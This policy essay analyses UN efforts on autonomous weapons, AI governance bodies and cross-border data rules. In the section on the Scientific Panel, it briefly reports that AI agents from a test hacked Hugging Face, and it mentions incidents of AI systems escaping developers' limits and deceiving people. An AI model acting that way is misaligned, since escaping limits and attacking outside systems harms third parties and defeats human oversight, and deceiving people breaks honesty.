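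The word "elaborate" is probably less damaging than it sounds. In 2019, the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the finished treaty in 2024. But that committee knew it was writing a treaty, and it could decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The experts on autonomous weapons do not know whether they are writing a treaty, and they cannot decide by a two-thirds vote. Losing "protocol" and any mention of prohibitions therefore matters more than the change of verb.

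The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write its instrument. Governments will decide whether to make it binding only after that, so a single country can block first the contents and then the legal form.

### What Russia, the United States and China want

Russia argues that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The first claim is partly right, since an army may not deliberately attack civilians, whatever weapon it uses. But general rules leave much unsettled, such as how closely a commander must supervise a drone that selects its own targets. Supporters of a treaty also point out that those who wrote the existing rules expected people to make these decisions.

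The United States preferred voluntary guidelines and proposed five more years of talks on them, which would have postponed the question to 2031. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before. During the conference, American delegates said Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week, but the delegates were still reluctant to accept a treaty, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

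Accounts differ on how much blame Russia and the United States share. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately wasting time and that the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept. Løvold holds both countries responsible and says both got what they wanted. The American delegation may well have been more constructive, but it never had to decide whether to block a treaty alone, because Russia was already blocking one.

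China was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, according to the same Guardian report, but this support may commit it to little. In a 2018 paper, China limited its concern to weapons that cannot be stopped once activated and can learn beyond what people expect of them. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. A protocol based on that definition would allow almost every system that China and its rivals are likely to build.

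The majority for a treaty was also less firm than it looked. France and Germany had joined the October call for a strict mandate, but at the conference France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Some of these governments might have opposed a treaty more openly if Russia had stood aside.

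### Was the result worth having?

The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, worked on the compromise with Elmer Schialer Salcedo of Peru. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a press release in which the Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". The ministry argued that consensus had ruled out an immediate mandate for a binding treaty, but that the agreement showed progress was possible despite geopolitical tensions. It also admitted that most of the work lay ahead (*Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»*, Corriere del Ticino, 2026).

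The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, likewise praised a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Supporters of the compromise can point out that the parties had previously asked for elements of a possible instrument and have now agreed to write the instrument itself.

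The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, accused governments of postponing the problem for two more years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said governments could negotiate a treaty in 15 months, so they did not need five years to agree on a mandate.

The critics are right that the mandate restrains nobody, since it doesn't require any government to cancel a weapon, supervise one more closely or disclose what it is building. Activists say that in a few cases armies have already used drones that can strike targets independently. Such drones may be common by 2028, and generals will be less willing to give up weapons they have learned to depend on.

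The Swiss were probably right that nothing better could have passed by consensus. But an open failure might have persuaded the majority of governments to leave the talks and write their own treaty. The compromise gives them a reason to wait until 2028, which would be a serious drawback if the talks fail again.

### Votes in the General Assembly

Russia has no veto in the General Assembly, which has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. All members can vote first in its First Committee, which handles disarmament, before the Assembly takes the final vote. The committee results show steady support and a change in the American position:

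| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

In October 2026, 163 states supported another resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

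The Assembly asked for little in its resolutions. In 2023, it asked Guterres to collect governments' views, and in 2024 it called for consultations in New York, where countries outside the weapons convention could take part. But a government can vote for more discussion without accepting any limit, as Britain did, so the 163 countries that voted for a resolution would not necessarily all sign a treaty.

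In 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea proposed the first resolution on military AI in general. The committee approved it by 165 votes to two, with Russia and North Korea against and six abstentions. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its development and use, and requested another report on governments' views. It won such wide support largely because it prohibited nothing new.

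A 2025 resolution on AI in the command of nuclear weapons was more contentious. It called on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of decisions to use the weapons. The committee approved it by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions, and the opponents included the United States and Russia. The United States had affirmed much the same principle with China in Lima a year earlier, under President Biden, so opposing the resolution did not necessarily mean rejecting human control. Nuclear powers dislike letting the General Assembly supervise their arsenals, even when they accept much of what it recommends.

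### Treaties made without the great powers

For three kinds of weapons, governments left consensus talks for conferences that could decide by vote:

| Treaty | Why its supporters left the consensus talks | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban, 1997 | A 1996 protocol restricted antipersonnel mines but did not ban them | Members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade almost ended |
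| Cluster munition ban, 2008 | The weapons convention's 2006 review conference refused to start negotiating a ban | Members destroyed all the stocks they had declared |
| Nuclear weapon ban, 2017 | The UN's main disarmament forum had produced no treaty for 20 years | No nuclear-armed state gave up a warhead |

Canada started the landmine process in October 1996 by inviting governments to return to Ottawa in just over a year to sign a ban. Negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula, and withdrew when it did not get them. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have insisted on the exceptions or blocked the treaty.

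The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, but it may still have influenced some countries that stayed out. American forces have hardly used antipersonnel mines since 1991, though part of this restraint predates the ban, as the United States stopped exporting mines in 1992. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, partly because deminers cleared large areas. Casualties then rose to more than 6,000 in 2024 as wars spread.

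The war in Ukraine has shown how fragile this achievement is. Russia has laid mines on a vast scale, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with antipersonnel mines. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then left the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A ban may reduce a weapon's use in ordinary times but still fail when a country thinks its survival is at stake.

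The cluster munition ban took slightly longer. Norway launched the process in February 2007, and negotiators in Dublin agreed on a text in May 2008. Docherty seems to have meant these 15 months. The last American manufacturer stopped making cluster munitions in 2016, although the United States had not joined the treaty. But Russia and Ukraine have both used them since 2022, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine in 2023. The treaty did much more to disarm its members than to restrain the countries most likely to fight a large war.

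The General Assembly itself called the conference on the nuclear ban, and 122 countries voted for the text in July 2017. By late 2025, fewer than 80 had joined. The treaty has not visibly changed any arsenal, but some supporters value it because it stigmatises nuclear weapons, and a few banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make them.

A majority could write a treaty on autonomous weapons in the same way. It could begin without Russia's permission, settle the definitions and bind dozens of countries that might otherwise buy these weapons. Governments that joined could stop their companies from selling parts for the weapons. Løvold concludes that countries serious about protecting people from AI weapons will have to look outside the convention.

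This seems right if the aim is a strong text, but such a treaty would probably do little to restrain the main military powers. Autonomous weapons are more useful to them than landmines. An enemy can jam the radio link between a pilot and a drone, but a drone that can finish its attack alone does not need the link. A country that expects its enemy to use such drones will be reluctant to give them up. Inspectors could also identify a mine much more easily than software that its owner can replace overnight.

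Governments could negotiate a treaty by vote while continuing to talk to Russia and the United States in Geneva. This would mainly require diplomatic effort from the majority, and the threat of a separate treaty might even make the great powers more flexible. The landmine ban went ahead without them and left them free to join later if their interests changed.

### The Scientific Panel

On AI in general, the UN has concentrated on evidence and discussion. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority.

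This complaint is odd because the body has so little power. Its mandate is to assess existing research and write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, which can describe risks but should not tell governments which policies to adopt. The body covers only non-military AI and cannot require companies to hand over data or allow tests.

The panel published its first report shortly before the July meeting in Geneva. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio explained the report's most serious warning in UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). He said evidence that AI systems deceive people is growing, and scientists cannot guarantee that more capable systems won't cause catastrophic harm, either on their own or through misuse. The lack of a guarantee is a good reason to investigate and take precautions, but it is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe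 is.

After AI agents from an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face that summer, the panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". The word fits incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' limits. A few incidents are weaker evidence about safeguards in general, because companies were also testing far more capable agents and looking harder for failures. To judge safeguards in general, governments would need to know how many tests went well, and companies hold most of that information.

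The other chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, described the report as independent science from every region, available to every government. But Stokel-Walker links to a critique in Tech Policy Press whose title says the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". Such doubts can arise because Guterres chose the candidates whom the Assembly appointed, because many AI experts have ties to companies, and because Bengio has publicly called for AI licences while chairing a panel that is supposed to avoid prescribing policy.

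The panel could ease these doubts by publishing its members' interests and explaining where they disagree. The doubts don't justify dismissing it, because experts who had no opinions about AI policy and had never worked with a developer would probably know less about the subject. A bigger weakness is that it depends on other people's research. Satellite photographs settled the argument over the Soviet missile gap because they supplied new facts, and the panel has no comparable way to examine unreleased models.

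### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations, according to Stokel-Walker. Many of the 118 countries that the UN's advisory body had found to be outside every major AI initiative could speak there.

They did not all want AI to slow down. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who led the meeting with Egriselda López of El Salvador, told UN News that developing countries feared falling so far behind that they could never catch up. López said some governments were still struggling with basic internet connections. A slower race between American and Chinese companies would help them mainly if it came with computing power, training or money.

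The meeting set no limits on AI. Under its format, the chairs summarise what participants said and look for common ground, which can help governments find allies. At another recent dialogue, France, Spain and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, formed a coalition on children's safety, which shows that a smaller group can act without waiting for all 193 members. But children's safety is a much less divisive subject than restraint on frontier AI.

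Tony Oweke, the former Kenyan diplomat, told Stokel-Walker that frontier companies had called for international action on AI safety but had not taken part in any meaningful way when the UN discussed it. He thought their appeals in September might change that. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants the UN to focus on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. Work on incidents would be a sensible next task because a UN system could include countries that the US-China channel leaves out.

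### The Security Council on 23 September

The Security Council has discussed AI since July 2023, when Britain called its first meeting on it. France organised the session of 23 September 2026 to consider malicious use and the danger of losing control of advanced models. According to Roytburg, the scheduled speakers were Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. The Council therefore planned to hear from the company whose agents carried out the summer's attack and from the company they attacked. It also invited the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot.

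Altman asked for common ways to measure AI capabilities, Bengio for incident reporting and licences, and Amodei for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Council took no decision, and the United States could have vetoed any resolution that created international controls.

Amodei's proposal would have the best chance of becoming a binding resolution. In 2004, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. The five permanent members supported it because none wanted terrorists to have them. A similar resolution could require governments to stop developers from releasing models that help people make a dangerous virus.

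That would be an achievement, but it would not slow the race between the United States and China. Some countries have also implemented Resolution 1540 slowly or incompletely, and the Council rarely punishes them. A resolution on AI would need an agreed test for deciding which models are too dangerous to release, so the measurement standards Altman requested would help.

On 24 November, the Council held another open debate on technology and conflict. The ICRC's president told it that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*). Three days earlier, the conference in Geneva had declined to start negotiating binding rules to prevent this.

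### When governments can change course

Governments will have several chances to strengthen these bodies. The Global Dialogue meets again in New York in 2027. The General Assembly plans to review the Global Digital Compact during its session from September 2027 to September 2028, which is why Oweke expects a chance to give the panel and the Dialogue "more teeth" in 2027 or 2028. The expert group on autonomous weapons also reports in 2028.

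These dates are late given the pace of AI, but governments don't have to wait for them. They could use a General Assembly resolution to extend the panel's mandate to military AI or to call a conference on autonomous weapons that decides by vote.

Guterres's successor takes office on 1 January 2027 and can press governments to use these openings, but will have no more power to bind them than Guterres had. Oweke thinks any UN role beyond hosting discussions depends on persuading the United States and its allies to take the organisation seriously. He calls persuading them "an extremely uphill task".

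## Rivalry over data and attempts to settle it

The Global Digital Compact, which led to the UN's scientific panel and dialogue on AI, also started talks on data. Governments come to these talks with different aims, and it is not obvious that they are racing each other.

### What states want from data

Much of the text that developers use to train AI models is on the public web. American and Chinese companies can both use Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A country that keeps its hospital records within its borders denies its rivals some useful training material, but this slows their AI development much less than a shortage of chips would.

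Intelligence services want data about other countries' citizens. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken personnel and security-clearance files on about 22 million people. The files described officials' debts, relatives and foreign contacts, information that would help a spy recruit or blackmail those officials.

Companies make money from data, and governments want some of the tax and jobs. States also want to control the cables that carry data and the centres that store it. In 2020 American officials opposed a planned undersea cable between Los Angeles and Hong Kong because they feared China would tap it, and its backers, Google and Facebook, dropped the Hong Kong link. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities order an American cloud company to hand over data it stores abroad.

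Data differs from weapons because copying it does not use it up. If a Chinese company copies an American database, the American owner still has it. Copying also makes agreements hard to verify. Inspectors can watch a government destroy a missile, but they cannot show that the government has deleted every copy of a file.

The value of data also depends on what other data it is combined with. In 2013 the computer scientist Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and his colleagues studied 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people, with the names removed. Four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of the people. Anyone who had such records and knew where an army officer lived and worked could probably follow the officer's movements. A file that is harmless today may become dangerous when a rival obtains a second one, so it is difficult to list which data is safe to export.

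### Is it a race?

The competition over data is less an arms race than a contest over who may hold data, where they may keep it and whose courts can demand it. Most data collection by states and companies is not mainly a response to a rival. American hospitals, for example, do not keep more records because Chinese hospitals do.

The restrictions can still create a security dilemma. When a government blocks foreign access to data to protect its citizens, other governments may see this as discrimination against their companies and respond with their own restrictions. Slowing data collection would do little to prevent this, so governments would have to agree on access.

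*The Future of Data Governance for Development* (Bovarini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a European model based on individual rights, an American one based on markets, and a Chinese one that treats data as a strategic resource of the state. The American and Chinese models have become more alike since the United States began to treat personal data as a matter of national security.

### Europe's transfer rules

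In 2013 Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor, revealed that US agencies were collecting vast amounts of data from American internet companies. The next year Russia passed a law requiring companies to keep Russians' personal data on servers in Russia. Russia had other reasons to want its police to have access to the data, but Snowden's revelations made the law easier to justify.

European governments mostly relied on privacy law. Companies may send personal data out of the European Union only if it stays protected. The European Commission can declare a country's protection adequate, or the sender and receiver can sign a standard contract.

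Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that American spies could read the data Facebook sent to the United States. His cases led the EU's highest court to strike down two transatlantic data agreements, in 2015 and 2020. President Biden then ordered American agencies to limit surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate, and created a body to hear Europeans' complaints. The European Commission approved a third agreement in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French politician, challenged it, lost in September 2025 and appealed.

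European regulators have fined companies for transferring data to both allies and rivals. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending data to the United States, and TikTok €530 million in 2025, mostly for transfers to China.

### China's export rules and the American reply

China's Data Security Law took effect on 1 September 2021. It sorts data by its importance to the state and forbids giving data stored in China to foreign police or courts without permission. This protects China against orders like those the CLOUD Act allows. The law also lets China retaliate against countries that discriminate against it in data or data technology.

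From September 2022, companies in China needed a government security review before they could export "important data" or personal data about large numbers of people. Officials left "important data" vague, so foreign companies could not tell what they were allowed to send to their own headquarters. In March 2024 the government relaxed the rules, exempting most companies that export ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people a year. No treaty required the change, but China wanted foreign investment. This suggests that economic cost can restrain a contest over data, as fatigue restrains arms races in Richardson's model.

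The United States was tightening its rules at about the same time. In February 2024 Biden ordered restrictions on bulk sales of sensitive data, and the Justice Department's rule took effect on 8 April 2025. It names China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela as countries of concern. Data brokers may not sell them bulk sensitive data about Americans, and companies may not give them access to bulk human genomic data. Companies that follow security requirements may still accept investment from those countries or hire staff and suppliers with links to them. The rule even covers anonymised and encrypted data, which makes sense given how easily de Montjoye's team could single people out.

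Both governments apply their rules once a company transfers data on enough people:

| Type of personal data | American threshold | Chinese threshold for a security review |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints and other biometrics | 1,000 people | 10,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices | 10,000 people |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people | 10,000 people |
| Ordinary identifying details | 100,000 people | 1 million people |

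Most of the American thresholds are lower, but they apply to transfers to only six countries, while China reviews transfers to any destination. The lists are similar, which is mildly encouraging. It suggests that officials in both countries worry about the same kinds of data, so they could at least agree on definitions.

The American rule controls sales and business deals but does nothing directly about theft, which is an obvious gap. It also hindered research. In April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health stopped researchers in the six countries from using its restricted databases of genetic and health data, which scientists use to study disease.

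### TikTok

In August 2020 Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app, TikTok. Within weeks China added the technology behind personalised recommendations to its list of controlled exports, so a sale that included TikTok's algorithm would need Beijing's consent. American courts blocked Trump's restrictions on the app, and Biden later withdrew them.

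Congress passed a law in April 2024 that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law, mainly because of the data TikTok collected on its 170 million American users. The concern had some basis, since ByteDance had admitted in 2022 that employees had looked at journalists' data while trying to identify who was leaking to the journalists. That incident did not show that the Chinese government had used TikTok to spy on Americans, but nobody outside ByteDance could easily rule that out.

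Trump, back in office, repeatedly postponed the TikTok ban while he negotiated with Beijing. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over protecting American users' data and retraining the algorithm on it. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15% of the venture, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. ByteDance also kept TikTok's advertising and shopping businesses.

The settlement eased tension over one app after more than five years, without involving any international body. But it sets no general rule, so the next popular Chinese app could start the same dispute. Critics also doubt that American users are safe from Chinese influence while ByteDance licenses the algorithm to the venture. A standard test of how an app handles data might have resolved some of these doubts sooner, though Congress would probably not have accepted an international inspector's findings.

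### How far data localisation has spread, and what it costs

Countries with no part in the US-China rivalry also restrict data. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, counted 100 data localisation measures in 40 countries by early 2023, more than half of them introduced in the previous decade. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that opposes such measures, counted 144 in 62 countries in 2021, up from 67 in 35 countries in 2017. Its total is higher, probably because it includes more indirect restrictions. Both counts show the spread of restrictions better than their severity, since a rule about tax records counts as much as one covering all personal data.

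India has required payment companies to store Indian payment data in India since 2018. In 2021 its central bank stopped Mastercard from taking on new customers for almost a year because it had not complied. Governments also adopt such rules to help their police obtain evidence, to collect tax or to encourage local data centres.

In 2025 the OECD and the World Trade Organization (WTO) published an estimate of what data rules cost. Their economists used trade figures and a survey of businesses to estimate how different rules affect the cost of trading and the trust that customers place in foreign suppliers. They then put these effects into a model of the world economy and compared three extreme cases with the present:

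| If every country... | World output | World exports |
|---|---|---|
| Fully restricted data flows | −4.5% | −8.5% |
| Removed all rules on data flows | About −1% | −2.1% |
| Allowed open flows with safeguards | +1.8% | +3.6% |

The second row implies that removing the rules would also do harm, because people buy less from foreign companies they don't trust with their data. Trust is the hardest part to measure, though, and no one has observed any of the three scenarios. The estimates also leave out the value of keeping secrets from foreign spies, so they cannot show that a particular security rule is a mistake. They are better evidence that a worldwide cycle of restrictions would be expensive.

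Localisation is particularly costly for small countries. If a secure local data centre costs a company $10 million a year, that is $1 per customer in a country where it has ten million customers, but $100 per customer where it has only 100,000, and the company may leave the smaller market. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET, 2026) notes that Africa has well under 1% of the world's data centre capacity. An African government that requires local storage may therefore have to depend on an American cloud company's local branch, and the CLOUD Act would still apply to the data there.

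### Rival proposals for a settlement

China proposed a Global Initiative on Data Security in September 2020, a month after the US government announced a "Clean Network" programme to keep Chinese companies out of phone networks, app stores, clouds and cables. Under the initiative, governments would not use technology for mass surveillance of other states or obtain data stored in another country without its permission, and companies would not build backdoors into their products. The Arab League supported the initiative in 2021.

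These are sensible promises, but the initiative has no way to check whether states keep them. American officials had already accused China of stealing the personnel files in the breach disclosed in 2015, so they had little reason to trust its promises. China could reply that Snowden had shown the United States breaking the same rules.

In November 2024 China proposed a second initiative, on cross-border data flows. It favours letting ordinary business data move freely and opposes stretching the idea of national security to restrict it. This principle appeals to foreign companies, though many would like China to apply it to its own "important data". In July 2026 China submitted another paper to the UN's cyber forum. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), the paper put forward a principle of "digital sovereignty", under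 which every country could choose its own AI technology without being forced to take sides. This principle does not settle whether a government should open or close its borders to data, because sovereignty can justify either.

Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, offered another approach in 2019, which he called "data free flow with trust". Countries would let data move freely once they were satisfied that the receiving country would protect it. G20 leaders endorsed the phrase that year, but India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to join the talks Abe launched to carry it out. One practical version is a system of cross-border privacy rules, in which an approved auditor certifies a company and every participating country recognises the certificate. Cory and Sinha (2025), in *The Case for U.S. Leadership on Global Data Governance*, want Washington to take the lead on such rules.

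Some advocates for poorer countries criticize the free flow of data. In *Critical Concerns on Data Governance and Development*, Gurumurthy (2026) argues that it lets the companies that moved first fence off data that others have shared. They can do this without taking the data away from anyone, because a company with the most computing power can get more out of the same data and then charge everyone else for the product. But if a poor country blocked the flow, its companies might lose access to foreign services, so charging for the data or sharing the product may serve it better than keeping the data at home.

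Trade negotiators have made slow progress. More than 80 WTO members agreed a text on electronic commerce in July 2024. It left out rules on free data flows and limits on data localisation, partly because the United States had withdrawn support for such rules in October 2023 to keep more freedom to regulate technology companies. The US did not support the final text either. Over 60 members have since adopted interim arrangements and hope to bring the agreement into force by mid-2027, according to Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026). The agreement would ban customs duties on electronic transmissions between its parties. A broader WTO moratorium on such duties, in place since 1998, has lapsed.

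Some regional trade agreements go further and limit data localisation directly, but they leave out most UN members. *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (Rangel, Vipra and Wallach, 2026) makes the opposite complaint, arguing that agreements modelled on the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada restrict governments' ability to regulate data transfers for reasons such as privacy, security and competition in AI. Such agreements usually contain exceptions for public policy, so the dispute is largely about how wide those exceptions should be.

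### The UN working group

In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group on data. The group has 27 member states, including the United States, China and India, and 27 members from business, universities, civil society and the technical community, according to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*. It works on common principles, ways to connect different data systems, sharing the benefits of data, and safe data flows across borders.

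At the group's first meeting, in May 2025, the United States said that countries should govern data nationally and that the group should exchange information instead of drafting universal principles. UN CSTD's *Chair's Summary* (2025) records that the American delegates also wanted to require consensus for every published text, even a summary of disagreements. Other members resisted. Under the rules adopted in July, the group still seeks consensus, but if members cannot agree on a point, the chair can describe their different views in a note. A single country therefore cannot keep a disagreement out of the report, which is an improvement on the weapons talks in Geneva, though it can still prevent the group from agreeing on a principle.

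The group is behind schedule. It planned to hold its sixth meeting before the Commission's session in April 2026, where its chair gave only an oral update (UNCTAD (2026)). The meeting was scheduled for June instead, with a first draft of the report on the agenda. In July the Commission's chair, Zhang (2026), said in *Briefing by Mr. Xian Zhang* that the Commission would consider the report at its next session, in April 2027, and then send it to the General Assembly. The group can still meet its deadline, the Assembly session that runs until September 2027, but governments will have spent two and a half years on a non-binding progress report.

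The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a network that advises on data and development, quotes the draft as stating that AI systems depend on "data quality, provenance, transparency, and accountability". The network wants the group to say more about AI. It points out that a company may be unable to remove data from a model after training, and that developers may move their training to countries with weak protection. A common minimum standard would reduce the incentive to move, which national laws cannot do alone, but it would have to cover the countries that hope to attract the developers.

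### Where a common rule could work

Weather data is the UN's best precedent. In December 1961 the General Assembly called for international cooperation on weather science, and two years later the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, launched the World Weather Watch. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged observations through it for the rest of the Cold War. In November 2026 members agreed to tighten the standards and oversight for this exchange (WMO, 2026). Each country benefits from the others' observations because storms cross borders, and comparison with neighbours' reports soon reveals a false or missing one. Even so, countries treated weather reports as military secrets in the Second World War.

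Agreement on sharing data about dangerous germs is harder to reach because the gains are less equal. A country that shares the genetic sequence of a new virus helps foreign companies make a vaccine that it may then be unable to buy. Members of the World Health Organization are negotiating a system that would combine rapid sharing with fair access to the resulting products. They now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The United States left the organisation in January 2026, so the system would lack one of the countries best able to supply vaccines.

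Sharing the profits from AI training data is a harder version of the same problem, because companies combine so many datasets that nobody can easily tell how much any one of them contributed. ODET describes a speech dataset in South Africa that African researchers can use for free, while others pay a fee that funds more local data. The owners charge for access upfront, so they don't have to trace the profits later. A UN body could write model licences of this kind without asking a great power to give up anything important.

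It could also help with ordinary business data. Governments could agree on what counts as health or location data, publish their transfer rules in a common form, and accept the same standard contract. A company in Ghana could then satisfy European, American and Chinese rules with less duplicated work. This would remove some accidental conflicts between national rules while leaving each country free to refuse a transfer.

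### What security services will not accept

Common definitions would not stop spying, and no general treaty forbids it. A ban would be nearly impossible to verify, because a thief can copy data without removing the original and keep the copy anywhere. The United States would also have to give up surveillance that its agencies consider essential, and China would have to change its 2017 intelligence law, which requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. The UN working group has avoided this subject because its mandate covers data only "as relevant for development".

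Rich democracies have agreed on a little more among themselves. In 2022 the OECD's 38 members and the European Union adopted principles for government access to personal data that companies hold, including legal limits and independent oversight. The principles do not cover everything spies do abroad, and neither China nor Russia has accepted them.

Europe's dispute with Washington shows that outside pressure can sometimes change surveillance rules. American companies needed European data, European judges could stop the transfers, and the US government changed its rules to restore them. The UN has no comparable power over any market. Even the European success may not last, because a president can withdraw a predecessor's order. In January 2025 Trump removed the Democratic members of a board that helps to oversee American surveillance, leaving it too few members to take formal decisions.
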